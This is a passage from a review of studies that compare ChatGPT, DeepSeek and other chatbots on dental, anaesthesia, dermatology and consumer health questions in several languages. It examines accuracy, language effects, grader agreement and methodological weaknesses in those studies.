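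GPT-5 and DeepSeek had similar totals for each question format. Each got 751 of the 871 ordinary questions right (86%) and 19 of the 37 with images. Their totals differed only on the 119 combination questions, of which GPT-5 got 86 right (72%) and DeepSeek 81 (68%). Newer models still did worse on these than on ordinary questions, and in endodontics they scored only 58% and 54% on them.

The examination authority publishes the questions on its website, and Karaaslan and colleagues warn that the models may have been trained on them. Some of the improvement since February could therefore come from memorization.

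ChatGPT has also clearly outperformed DeepSeek on the 74 text-only anatomy questions in this examination. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices*, a review by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a test in which GPT-4o got 98.6% of them right and DeepSeek V3 89.2%, a gap of seven questions.

### Twenty questions about children's teeth

In *Pedodonti Sorularının Yanıtlanmasında Yapay Zekâ Performansına Dilin Etkisi*, a paper in Turkish, Hato and Peker tested how language affects AI answers to 20 multiple-choice questions about children's dentistry. They wrote the questions themselves, had two specialists review them and paid a professional translator for the English version.

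ChatGPT scored 89% in both languages. Hato and Peker asked each of the 20 questions ten times in each language, so each percentage is based on 200 answers, and the whole study on 800. They collected the answers in June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT-4.0 and DeepSeek R1.

| Chatbot | Language | Right answers out of 200 | Accuracy | Lowest and highest of the ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
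| ChatGPT | Turkish | 178 | 89% | 80% and 95% |
| ChatGPT | English | 178 | 89% | 60% and 100% |
| DeepSeek | Turkish | 180 | 90% | 80% and 95% |
| DeepSeek | English | 185 | 92.5% | 90% and 95% |

The differences between the chatbots and between the languages were not significant. ChatGPT's averages were identical, but its English scores varied widely: it got all 20 questions right in one round and only 12 in another. Without the worse round, its English average would have been 92%, the same as DeepSeek's. A team that asked each question only once could have found a large language effect in either direction.

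Repeating the questions reduces this kind of noise, but the study covers only 20 questions. The statistical test treated all 200 answers as independent, although ten answers to the same question mostly show whether the model gets that one fact right. With so few questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate language effect.

Hato and Peker also compared the Turkish and English answers in pairs. ChatGPT's answers were both right or both wrong in 168 of 200 pairs, and DeepSeek's in 175. Kappa was only 0.18 for ChatGPT and 0.22 for DeepSeek, as often happens when nearly all the answers are right. Of ChatGPT's 22 wrong answers in English, 16 were right in Turkish. Language may explain some of these differences, but ChatGPT's score also changed between rounds in the same language, and the published counts don't separate the two causes.

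### A benchmark with 16 fields

*DentalBench* is the largest dental test of these models, with 36,597 questions in English and Chinese on 16 fields, from oral anatomy to orthodontics. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) evaluated 14 models on the fifth of the questions they had set aside for testing.

| Questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one right answer | 73.98% | 68.28% | 60.04% |
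| Chinese, one right answer | 64.86% | 69.28% | 76.06% |
| Chinese, several right answers | 37.30% | 41.35% | 43.51% |

GPT-4o led R1 by 14 points in English but trailed it by 11 in Chinese. This resembles the result for prostate radiotherapy, where each chatbot did better in its maker's language.

However, the English and Chinese questions in DentalBench are different, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of language. The English questions have four options and come from public collections of medical questions. The Chinese questions have five options and come from Chinese dental textbooks and the national dental licensing examination of 1999 to 2021. R1 may have done worse in English because of the language, because the questions were harder, or because they followed another country's teaching. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets do not match. The benchmark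 does show which model did better within each set.

R1's low English score is hard to explain. It was eight points below V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, and slightly below GPT-4o mini, even though R1 had got 92% of American medical licensing questions right. The models had to reply with only the letter of the answer, which may not suit a reasoning model, but they got the same instruction in Chinese, where R1 came first.

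Strict marking can considerably lower scores on questions with several right answers. R1 found the complete set of right answers on only 43.5% of these questions, but most of its failed answers were nearly right. About 89% of the options it picked were right, and it found about 87% of all the right options.

DentalBench also has open questions, marked automatically with BERTScore, which estimates how similar each reply is in meaning to a reference answer. In English, GPT-4o scored 31 out of 100 and R1 scored 21. A small Qwen model with 3 billion weights scored 34, although it got only 42% of the English multiple-choice questions right, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. BERTScore probably favours replies that match the reference in length and phrasing, so these scores are poor evidence of how much dentistry a model knows.

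*Large language models as data-driven engines for benchmarking preventive and clinical knowledge* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with students in a smaller test. It used 300 questions from the graduation examinations of a Chinese dental school and ran them three times in June 2025. R1 averaged 90%, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 80% and GPT-4o 71%. The 93 final-year students who had sat the same examinations averaged 74%, but they had a two-hour limit and the chatbots did not. The abstract gives R1's overall accuracy as 92.33%, but that is its score on the 2023 examination alone.

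R1's lead over GPT-4o in Chinese is about as large as on the general licensing examination. On the 2025 paper, R1 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The test compared only three averages per model, and these must have varied a good deal from run to run.

### Patients' questions about root canal treatment

Demir Cicek and Cicek (2025), in *Evaluating the Response of AI-Based Large Language Models to Common Patient Concerns*, wrote 37 questions in English that patients might ask about root canal treatment, such as whether it hurts, when they can eat and whether the tooth will turn dark. They based the questions on the patient pages of the American Association of Endodontists. They asked DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each question once and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

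| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.81 | 4.78 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.83 | 3.81 |

DeepSeek's lead over each of the others was significant on both scales. Its accuracy score fits thirty 5s and seven 4s.

GPT-5 scored exactly 4 for accuracy on all 37 questions. On this scale, a 4 allows for minor errors of fact or wording, and a 5 means the answer is fully correct. GPT-5 is unlikely to have made a small mistake in every answer, including those to "What is a root canal treatment?" and "Can I drive after a root canal treatment?". Demir Cicek and Cicek describe the answers of GPT-5 and Gemini as more limited and general than DeepSeek's. They may have given a 4 to answers that were correct but brief, in which case the accuracy score partly measures comprehensiveness.

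The two graders were the authors. They removed the chatbots' names and obvious signs of style, scored independently and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.92 for accuracy. But that figure pools the answers of all three chatbots, and the graders would also have agreed closely if both had preferred DeepSeek's fuller style.

Some of the questions have no single right answer. The answers to "How much does root canal treatment cost?" and "Is root canal treatment covered by dental insurance?" depend on the country, which the questions did not name. The questions came from an American source, but the graders work in Turkey.

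It is also uncertain which OpenAI model they tested. The paper dates the use of GPT-5 to July 2025, but OpenAI released it in August. It also describes access through both the official websites and self-hosted copies, but proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini cannot be self-hosted. The result is therefore best read as two dentists preferring DeepSeek's answers to those of a ChatGPT model from mid-2025.

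### The same questions every day for a month

Dental injuries are a good test of whether answers change, because the right first step may depend on one fact, such as whether a lost tooth is a permanent tooth or a milk tooth. If a child knocks out a permanent tooth, someone should usually put it back in its socket at once, but a milk tooth should stay out because putting it back can damage the permanent tooth underneath.

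Lisboa, Braido and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of five free large language models in dental trauma*, turned the guidelines of the International Association of Dental Traumatology into 60 statements, such as "An avulsed primary tooth should never be replanted" (a knocked-out milk tooth should never be put back in). Every afternoon for 30 days in February and March 2025, they asked five free chatbots in Portuguese whether each statement was true or false, once with the statement alone and once with an instruction to answer as a dentist who follows the latest guidelines. This produced 18,000 answers.

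| Chatbot | Accuracy, bare statement | Accuracy, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 91% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 90% |
| Meta AI | 88% | 88% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 88% | 87% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% |

DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT was statistically significant, but it was only one or two of the 60 statements. Guessing would score 50%, so the same accuracy is less impressive here than on a five-option examination. The instruction made almost no difference.

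The answers barely changed from day to day. DeepSeek had the highest intraclass correlation between days, 0.95 for the bare statements. In the statistical model for all five chatbots, the spread between statements was about 15 times the spread between days.

DeepSeek's mistakes were consistent too, as GPT-4o's were in the Chinese nursing examination. On a typical day DeepSeek got about six of the 60 statements wrong, probably much the same six each time, so asking it again would rarely have revealed an error.

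DeepSeek's R1 answered less consistently in a second trauma study. For *Comparative Benchmark of Seven Large Language Models for Traumatic Dental Injury Knowledge*, Termteerapornpimol, Kulvitit and colleagues (2025) wrote 125 yes/no questions from the same association's guidelines and asked each one five times. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers.

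| Model | Accuracy | Kappa across five runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.4% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.7% | 0.92 |

R1 was the most accurate of the seven models, but its lead over GPT-4o was not significant. The team had also tested the OpenAI models some months before R1, between August and December 2024. R1 was the least consistent model, while GPT-4o mini was the most consistent but one of the least accurate.

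On the 25 questions about knocked-out teeth, GPT-4o got 18 right in every run, so it probably made the same seven mistakes each time. R1 averaged nearly 22, but its score varied between runs. Someone who asked R1 the same question twice and got different answers would at least know to check.

The two trauma studies' results probably differ because Lisboa and colleagues tested V3, which answers directly. R1 writes a new chain of reasoning each time, and a different step early on can lead to a different answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zeng and colleagues found R1 more consistent than GPT-4o on the Chinese graduation papers. R1's answers may vary little on easy questions and more on hard ones.

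Six of the seven models in the second study, including R1, did worst on luxations, injuries in which a tooth is loose or has moved but is still in the mouth. The seven models averaged 68% on these questions, and R1 scored 79%. Dentists distinguish several kinds of luxation by small differences in the tooth's position and looseness, and each is treated differently, so these questions leave more room for confusion than the question of whether to put a knocked-out milk tooth back in.

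### Why the best model for patients can lose in the examination

The root canal study and the large Turkish examination test both included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and a version of DeepSeek V3, but the three models' ranking in one was the reverse of their ranking in the other.

| Model | Patients' questions, accuracy out of 5 | Turkish specialty examination |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (V3.2 in the examination) | 4.81 | 82.9% |
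| GPT-5 | 4.00 | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.83 | 89.1% |

The studies differ in language, date and DeepSeek version. Gemini came last in answering patients' questions, but in the examination it was clearly ahead of DeepSeek and GPT-5, which were level.

One reason is that the two tests require different knowledge. Thousands of dental websites cover what patients want to know about root canal treatment, so all three models can probably supply that information, and their scores then depend on how they present it. The examination tests details that only specialists need, and the models differ in which of these they can supply.

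Mistakes also count differently in graded answers and examination questions. If a chatbot made ten statements about recovery after a root canal and got one slightly wrong, a grader would probably give it 4 out of 5. It would get nothing on an examination question that tested only that statement. R1 showed the effect of strict marking in DentalBench, where it chose most of the right options but got the full set less than half the time.

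A short, correct answer earns full marks in a multiple-choice exam, where only the chosen letter counts, but loses points for comprehensiveness when a panel grades it. If the graders also give short answers lower accuracy scores, as seems likely for GPT-5, a model can score lower on accuracy than another without having made more mistakes. Dentists could test this by asking the models for answers of equal length, or by counting factual errors separately from missing information.

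Patients' questions and examination questions also require different knowledge of the same topic. A general answer serves a patient who asks whether a root canal is painful, because anaesthetic makes it tolerable for nearly everyone. An examiner is more likely to ask about the exception, such as why an inflamed lower molar is hard to numb and which injection to try next, so a model that answers the patient's question very well can still fail the examiner's.

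## Anaesthesia questions in English and Turkish, and graders who disagree

Eleven anaesthetists gave ChatGPT slightly higher marks than DeepSeek for answers in English and the same marks for answers in Turkish. They also rated both chatbots' English answers above their Turkish ones. But they agreed so little about which answers were good that ChatGPT's lead in English is weak evidence that its answers were better. The gap between the languages is more believable, mainly because other teams have found similar gaps.

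### Ten questions and four sets of answers

Yörükoğlu, Aksu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Equally Across Languages?*, used ten questions that an earlier team had collected from the patient pages of leading American anaesthesia departments. The questions cover topics such as how general anaesthesia works, who will give it and when to stop eating before surgery. Two of the authors translated the questions into Turkish, and the others checked that the two versions matched.

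In March 2025 the team put each question in a new session to the free DeepSeek V3 and to the paid version of "ChatGPT 4.0". The latter could have been GPT-4 or GPT-4o, since paying users could choose either at the time. The list of questions opens with an instruction to answer as an anaesthetist and to assume that the patient has no contraindications (medical reasons to avoid a treatment). But the sixth question comes from a patient with existing illnesses and past complications from anaesthesia, so a chatbot that followed the instruction closely might leave out warnings that this patient needs.

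To find graders, the team emailed all 739 members of the Turkish Regional Anaesthesia Society. Thirty replied, twenty of those had good enough English, and eleven finished the marking. None was an author. The panel was large for this kind of research. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies and found that most panels had five members or fewer.

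The graders rated six criteria on a Likert scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Accuracy, comprehensiveness and safety made up the content score, and understanding, empathy and ethics made up the communication score.

| | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, Turkish | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4.13 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.81 |
| Communication | 4.12 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 3.76 |
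| Overall | 4.13 | 3.78 | 3.96 | 3.78 |
| Ratings of 4 or 5 | 77.8% | below 70% | 70.6% | below 70% |

ChatGPT scored 0.17 of a point higher than DeepSeek in English. The two were level in Turkish because ChatGPT's score dropped by 0.35 of a point, about twice as much as DeepSeek's. This doesn't contradict the prostate radiotherapy study, where each chatbot did better in its maker's language, because neither company's home language is Turkish.

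According to the abstract, DeepSeek's English answers were better than its Turkish ones on communication (p = 0.001), but the results section reports no difference. The detailed table gives p = 0.059, so the results section is right. The discussion also describes DeepSeek's English answers as better on safety, but the table gives p = 0.112 for that comparison.

Yörükoğlu and colleagues write that the answers contained no unsafe or inaccurate recommendations, but their own marks don't support this. At least one grader gave each chatbot, in each language, the lowest possible mark for safety on at least one question. A grader who gave this mark may have seen a real danger or may have used the scale differently from the others, and the marks alone don't show which.

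The team also ran 120 tests comparing the chatbots separately on every question, criterion and language. At least 117 of the p-values are above 0.05. If the chatbots were equally good, about six could fall below 0.05 by chance, so ChatGPT did not clearly do better on any single question. Its lead appears only when the team adds all the marks together.

### What an agreement of 0.03 means

Yörükoğlu and colleagues measured rater agreement with an intraclass correlation, calculated like this:

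reliability of one grader = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + remaining variance)

The remaining variance is there because graders prefer different answers, and because anyone's marks wobble a little from day to day.

The figure was 0.03 for a single grader, meaning that only about 3% of the variation in marks reflected differences between answers that the graders agreed on. For the average of all eleven graders, it was 0.23.

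The second figure follows from the first. When a team averages several graders' marks, their personal quirks partly cancel out, while any real difference between the answers stays the same size. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* graders, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With eleven graders and the published single-grader figure of 0.03, this gives 0.33 / 1.30 = 0.25, slightly more than the published 0.23. The difference comes from rounding, because working backwards from 0.23 gives a single-grader figure of 0.23 / (11 − 10 × 0.23) = 0.0264, which rounds to 0.03.

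A common target is 0.75. In *Anesthesiologists’ Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, the investigators chose it in advance as their threshold for consistent ratings, and then missed it in a preliminary check. To find how many graders like these eleven it would take to reach 0.75, the formula can be turned round:

k = 0.75 × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − 0.75))

The team had trouble finding eleven anaesthetists to mark every answer. Using r = 0.0264, it would have needed about 110, or 97 with r rounded to 0.03.

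The low agreement may be due to the answers being similar in quality rather than to careless grading, since the four average scores lie between 3.78 and 4.13.

### What this does to the headline result

With agreement between graders at 0.23, the marks for individual answers are nearly useless. A second panel of eleven anaesthetists would probably rank the forty answers quite differently. Each chatbot's average over ten questions is steadier, because every grader marked both chatbots and a harsh grader lowered both scores. So ChatGPT may really have been a little better in English.

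The reported p-value (p < 0.001) makes that result look more certain than it is. If the test had used one average per grader for each chatbot, the lowest possible p-value would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or 0.00098, and reaching it would require all eleven graders to prefer ChatGPT. So either the panel was unanimous, which is hard to reconcile with its low agreement, or the test counted each grader's marks on different questions as separate evidence. Those marks are not independent, because a grader who likes ChatGPT's style may favour it on every question.

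The graders' standards also differed far more than the chatbots' scores did. The confidence interval for ChatGPT's English score runs from 3.65 to 4.61, which implies that the graders' individual averages had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, four times ChatGPT's lead.

With a smaller panel, the result can depend on who is on it. *The Quality of AI-Generated CABG Counseling* compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek in a blinded review of their answers to 40 patient questions about heart bypass surgery. One reviewer found ChatGPT easier to understand, another found DeepSeek more accurate, and the others saw no significant difference. The topic also matters. *Artificial Intelligence as a Support Tool for Preoperative Patient Education in Anesthesiology* compared five chatbots and found that their relative performance changed from one branch of anaesthesia to another.

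Other studies have also found a language gap. *A comparative study of English and Japanese ChatGPT responses* (Ando, Sato and colleagues, 2024) put the same ten questions to an older version of ChatGPT and found its English answers better than its Japanese ones. This is not a fully independent check, because one researcher worked on both that study and the anaesthesia study. *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses*, a study of questions about dentures, is more helpful because its questions were originally in Turkish. The chatbots still averaged 3.96 in English and 3.66 in Turkish, so a clumsy translation into Turkish can't explain that gap.

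Yörükoğlu and colleagues suggest that the models draw mainly on English medical text and rephrase it in Turkish, which can make it less clear. They did not test this. The choice of graders may also have widened the gap. All of them had advanced English, and many had taken specialist examinations or given talks in English. People who learned much of their anaesthesia in English may find an English explanation more natural than a Turkish one, while a Turkish patient would not.

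### Emojis, order and length

The team hid the chatbots' names and shuffled the answers but left in ChatGPT's emojis, which would have taken a few minutes to remove. A grader who had used ChatGPT could have recognised its answers from them. Nobody knows whether the emojis helped or hurt its score. Some doctors find them friendly, which might raise the mark for empathy, and others find them out of place in a conversation about surgery.

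Graders always read a chatbot's English answer to a question before its Turkish one, so anything missing from the Turkish answer would stand out. They may also have found the Turkish answer repetitive. Yörükoğlu and colleagues point out that graders could go back and change their marks, but people rarely do so when filling in a long form. Showing Turkish first to half of the graders would have balanced the effect.

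The team did not count the words in the answers either, so it couldn't check whether graders gave higher marks to longer ones. In the heart bypass study, DeepSeek's answers averaged 213 words and ChatGPT's 189.

The most serious weakness is that nobody told the graders what the six criteria meant. "Safety" could mean that an answer contains nothing dangerous, or that it includes every warning a patient should have. An anaesthetist using the first meaning might give a short answer a 5, while a colleague using the second might give it a 2. Yörükoğlu and colleagues accept that this may have added to the variation in scores.

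The fifth question had a different problem because it asks whether an anaesthetist or a Certified Registered Nurse Anesthetist, an American profession, will give the anaesthetic. It was the only question on which the English answers did not do better overall. The authors attribute this to differences in national law and do not think it affected the other results much.

### Hives: dermatologists and patients as graders

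*Evaluating Generative AI Large Language Models for Urticaria Management* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1 and ChatGPT-4o on urticaria, or hives, an itchy rash of raised weals. On 9 February 2025, the team asked the chatbots twelve questions in Chinese. The graders were 29 dermatologists and 38 other people, a mix of healthy volunteers and patients from the team's department in Xi'an, China. They marked the answers from 0 (awful) to 3 (excellent) without knowing which chatbot had written them.

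Dermatologists judged accuracy, completeness and four other qualities, while the other graders judged only how simple and understandable the answers were. This division makes sense because patients know better than doctors whether a patient can follow an explanation. In the anaesthesia study, anaesthetists had to estimate how well patients would understand the answers.

Share of "excellent" ratings:

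| Graders | Criterion | DeepSeek R1 | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | Accuracy | 75.9% | 62.9% |
| Dermatologists | Completeness | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| Dermatologists | Simplicity | 58.9% | below 50% |
| Non-dermatologists | Simplicity | 70.4% | 55.0% |
| Non-dermatologists | Understandability | 72.6% | 65.4% |

Both groups preferred DeepSeek, and all of these differences were significant when the team pooled the twelve questions. The significance comes from the pooling, as in the anaesthesia study. No single question showed a significant difference in accuracy.

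Length probably explains part of the result. DeepSeek's answers were shorter on eleven of the twelve questions and averaged about 520 words, compared with 860 for ChatGPT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the simplicity scores. But the dermatologists also rated DeepSeek's answers as more complete, even though they were shorter.

Yang and colleagues compared the answers with an international guideline and found that ChatGPT contradicted it on three questions and DeepSeek on none. Yet the dermatologists' median accuracy scores for the two models were the same on all three questions. In one answer, ChatGPT described omalizumab, a common treatment for long-lasting hives, as a drug against interleukin-5, when it blocks IgE, an antibody involved in allergies. That answer received a median score of 3, or "excellent", as did DeepSeek's correct answer.

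A large panel did not prevent this. Averaging cancels out random differences between graders, but it doesn't help if most of them miss the same error. The panel may also have been less expert than it sounds, since 17 of the 29 dermatologists were 25 or younger and probably still in training. The four-step scale also had no separate score for factual errors, so a grader who noticed the error about omalizumab could still have rated the whole answer excellent.

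The count of three mistakes for ChatGPT and none for DeepSeek is open to question. Yang and colleagues marked ChatGPT down for suggesting antihistamines when omalizumab fails, which such patients have normally tried already. But their summary of DeepSeek's answer to the same question also lists "other antihistamines", and they did not count that as a contradiction.

### How to make graders agree

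A well-defined criterion describes something that a grader can find in the answer. For the question about when to stop eating and drinking before surgery, it could be:

*The answer tells a healthy adult to stop eating at least six hours before planned surgery and to stop drinking clear fluids at least two hours before.*

An answer would get 2 points for giving both fasting times and 1 for leaving one out. It would get 0 for giving a shorter time than the guideline allows, because food in the stomach can enter the lungs during anaesthesia. A second criterion could check whether the answer tells people with diabetes to ask the hospital for their own instructions. If two graders still disagree, one has probably misread the answer, and they can settle it by rereading it.

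Better criteria save far more work than extra graders. The table applies the Spearman-Brown formula to different levels of single-grader reliability.

| Reliability of one grader | Average of eleven graders | Graders needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 (anaesthesia study) | 0.23 | about 110 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 27 |
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 12 |
| 0.40 | 0.88 | 5 |
| 0.58 | 0.94 | 3 |

The 0.58 in the last row comes from *ChatGPT delivers mostly satisfactory but occasionally inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers*, in which eight raters marked ChatGPT-4o's replies to surgeons' questions about keyhole hip surgery. Their four-point scale described each level by how much clarification the answer needed. All eight gave the worst mark, for unsatisfactory or potentially unsafe answers, to the answer on how to position the patient. The scale is only part of the explanation, because these answers also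 varied much more in quality than the anaesthesia ones, with average marks from 1.3 to 4.0.

But graders can agree even when nearly all the answers are good. In *Evaluation of Arabic-Language AI Chatbot Responses to Migraine-Related Questions*, four raters used standard instruments to score answers from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and two other chatbots. The average quality score was about 4.7 out of 5, and agreement was around 0.8. Even if the 0.8 applies to the four raters' average, it implies agreement of about 0.5 for a single rater.

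Google Research proposes replacing rating scales with a small set of precise yes-or-no questions for each answer. Evidence from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria by doctors, suggests that this helps but doesn't remove disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 doctors in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which corresponds to a kappa somewhat under 0.4. They mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

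Differences in strictness between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in these judgements. A yes-or-no question probably leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale, on which the anaesthetists' averages differed widely. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when the conversation lacked information about the patient or had ambiguous wording. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A team can therefore improve agreement a little by writing the patient's age, illnesses and drugs into the question, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

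Specialists also agreed closely when they judged treatment options one at a time for NOHARM, a benchmark of potentially harmful advice. Anaesthetists could likewise judge a chatbot's answer one statement at a time, and use a short practice round on sample answers to find out where they interpret a criterion differently.

Some teams now use another language model as the grader, which makes marking cheap enough to repeat. But in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three strong models from different companies marked the same HealthBench answers one criterion at a time, and their verdicts varied. A model can also mark thousands of answers consistently and miss the same kind of error every time, as a panel of doctors can.

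## The same health questions asked in two languages

For everyday health questions, the leading chatbots are now about as accurate in Chinese as in English. Doctors who mark longer answers rate DeepSeek R1 slightly higher in English than in French, but find no English advantage for OpenAI's o3. The gap with English is much wider for languages with little text on the web, such as Swahili and Zulu, especially in open-weight models.

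### Eleven chatbots and 150 yes-or-no questions

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, asked eleven chatbots the same 150 questions in English and Chinese in May 2025. The questions came from the Text Retrieval Conference, an American programme for testing search engines, which had used them in 2019, 2021 and 2022 to study health misinformation. A typical one is "Can cranberries prevent urinary tract infections?" Experts had already settled on a yes or no answer to each question.

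The team at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing tested GPT-4.5, DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 3 and six other Chinese chatbots. They entered every question by hand on the chatbots' public websites, starting a new chat each time. They asked each question once on its own and once with an instruction to answer as a committee of leading scientists and doctors, collecting 6,600 answers in all.

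A clinician trained in both languages translated the questions into Chinese, another clinician translated them back into English, and a senior clinician settled the differences. Native speakers then checked that the Chinese read naturally. The paper reports that 580 of 600 items matched on the first pass, but does not explain how 150 questions became 600 items.

The two translators also marked all the answers, with the chatbots' names hidden. They agreed closely on accuracy (kappa above 0.80).

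### Almost the same accuracy in both languages

With the plain question, the eleven chatbots together got 95.27% right in English and 93.82% in Chinese. The table gives each chatbot's number of right answers out of 150, calculated from the percentages Wu and colleagues publish for each year's questions.

| Chatbot | Chinese | English | Change in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 144 | 140 | −4 |
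| GPT-4.5 | 144 | 144 | 0 |
| Doubao | 143 | 143 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142 | 144 | +2 |
| Qwen 3 | 142 | 144 | +2 |
| Hunyuan T1 | 142 | 145 | +3 |
| ERNIE X1 Turbo | 140 | 143 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 139 | 144 | +5 |
| Grok 3 | 139 | 146 | +7 |
| ChatGLM 4 | 138 | 138 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 135 | 141 | +6 |
| All eleven | 1,548 of 1,650 | 1,572 of 1,650 | +24 |

DeepSeek was the only chatbot that did worse in English, with ten mistakes compared with six in Chinese, but chance could explain the gap. The paper does not show how many questions it missed in both languages. If it missed all six of the same questions in English, a sign test on the other four gives a p-value of 0.125. If it missed no question in both languages, the test compares ten mistakes with six and gives a p-value of 0.45.

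Wu and colleagues report some of these scores with the wrong denominator. They give ChatGPT's Chinese score as 1,584 out of 1,650, but ChatGPT answered only 150 questions in Chinese and got 144 right. The reported figures are 11 times too large because 1,650 is the total number of answers from all eleven chatbots, which is the right denominator only for the overall accuracy. Someone who took the fraction literally would put the margin of error at less than a third of its true width. Wu and colleagues also give ChatGLM's English score as 88.65%, which is its Chinese score with the committee instruction. With the plain English question, it scored 92%.

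In Wu and colleagues' test across all the chatbots, language had no clear effect on accuracy (p = 0.41). This is better evidence than the regression coefficient of 0.00 (p = 0.99) that led them to call the effect "precisely null". The regression uses ChatGLM as its baseline, so that coefficient describes only ChatGLM, which happened to get 138 questions right in each language.

### Why the scores could hardly differ

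The test had a strong ceiling effect. DeepSeek and ChatGPT each answered 144 of the 150 questions correctly in Chinese, so another model would have needed a perfect score to be significantly better than either in a paired test. Random guessing would get about 75 right.

The questions have been public for a long time, so some chatbots may have memorised them. Six of the chatbots, including DeepSeek and ChatGPT, also had web search on, so they could have found the answers online or found different sources in each language.

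The team did not recheck the answer key, so some of it may be out of date. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, found in 2012 that cranberries did little to prevent urinary tract infections, but concluded in 2023 that they help some groups, including women with repeated infections.

The committee instruction reduced the chatbots' right answers by 63 in English and 33 in Chinese, leaving them slightly more accurate in Chinese (1,515 right answers against 1,509). The drop may be partly because the instruction allowed a chatbot to reply that it did not know, which the graders counted as wrong. With this instruction, language made the most difference for Grok, whose score fell from 146 to 133 in English but rose from 139 to 142 in Chinese.

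The team then retried the 180 questions that chatbots had got wrong when asked plainly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 87 of them, and supplying search results corrected 71. Telling the chatbot that its first answer was wrong corrected 100, although a yes-or-no question leaves only one other answer. The team tried all this only on wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the methods would also make right answers wrong.

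### DeepSeek's English was harder to understand

The graders also scored each answer from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, precision and understandability. DeepSeek's Chinese answers had the highest understandability score, 7.92, while its English answers scored 7.22. This was the only difference between its Chinese and English answers that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

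The drop probably reflects something in DeepSeek's English answers, though Wu and colleagues did not investigate what. English may be the graders' second language, but they found no comparable drop in the other chatbots' English answers. Both graders were clinicians, so patients might not have noticed the difference.

Wu and colleagues regard their overall ranking as independent confirmation, but it isn't independent, because understandability is one of the four scores that go into it. The ranking uses a method called TOPSIS, which imagines one chatbot with the best score in the field on every measure and another with the worst, and places each real chatbot between them:

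score = distance from the worst / (distance from the worst + distance from the best)

DeepSeek ranked second in Chinese, with a score of 0.93, and eighth in English, with 0.70. These scores exaggerate small differences because they measure each chatbot only against the others. ChatGLM scored 0.00 in English despite getting 92% of the questions right.

### What a careful translation leaves out

Back-translation can show that a Chinese question means the same as the English one, but not that Chinese people would ask it. For example, someone in Chengdu may want to know whether a herbal remedy is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, which a question set first written in English may leave out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

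*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviewed multilingual medical tests and found that most translate the questions but keep the original answers. A different answer in another language then counts as an error, even if it follows the local guideline. For instance, American doctors estimate fracture risk from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while the guideline in German-speaking countries uses a tool with about fifty more.

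In one example from the review, a chatbot advised Indian women on diet during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Under the HealthBench marking criteria, advice about fish that was suitable for India lost marks because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

Professionals disagree about whether a chatbot's answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to the local culture. Bui and colleagues put this question to 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. The anthropologists favoured adaptation, while doctors and language-technology researchers were divided. The language of a question also doesn't reliably show which country the user is in, since someone asking in Spanish could be in Madrid or Buenos Aires.

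### Heart disease in Chinese and English

The heart disease study, *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, used open questions, so a chatbot could lose marks for a poor explanation as well as a wrong fact. Three doctors wrote 25 questions that patients might ask about narrowed arteries. In May 2025 the team asked DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini each question five times in each language, which gave 750 answers. The team removed R1's displayed reasoning and other signs of which chatbot had written each answer, and three cardiologists then marked them. Averaging the scores for the five repeats left 150 scores.

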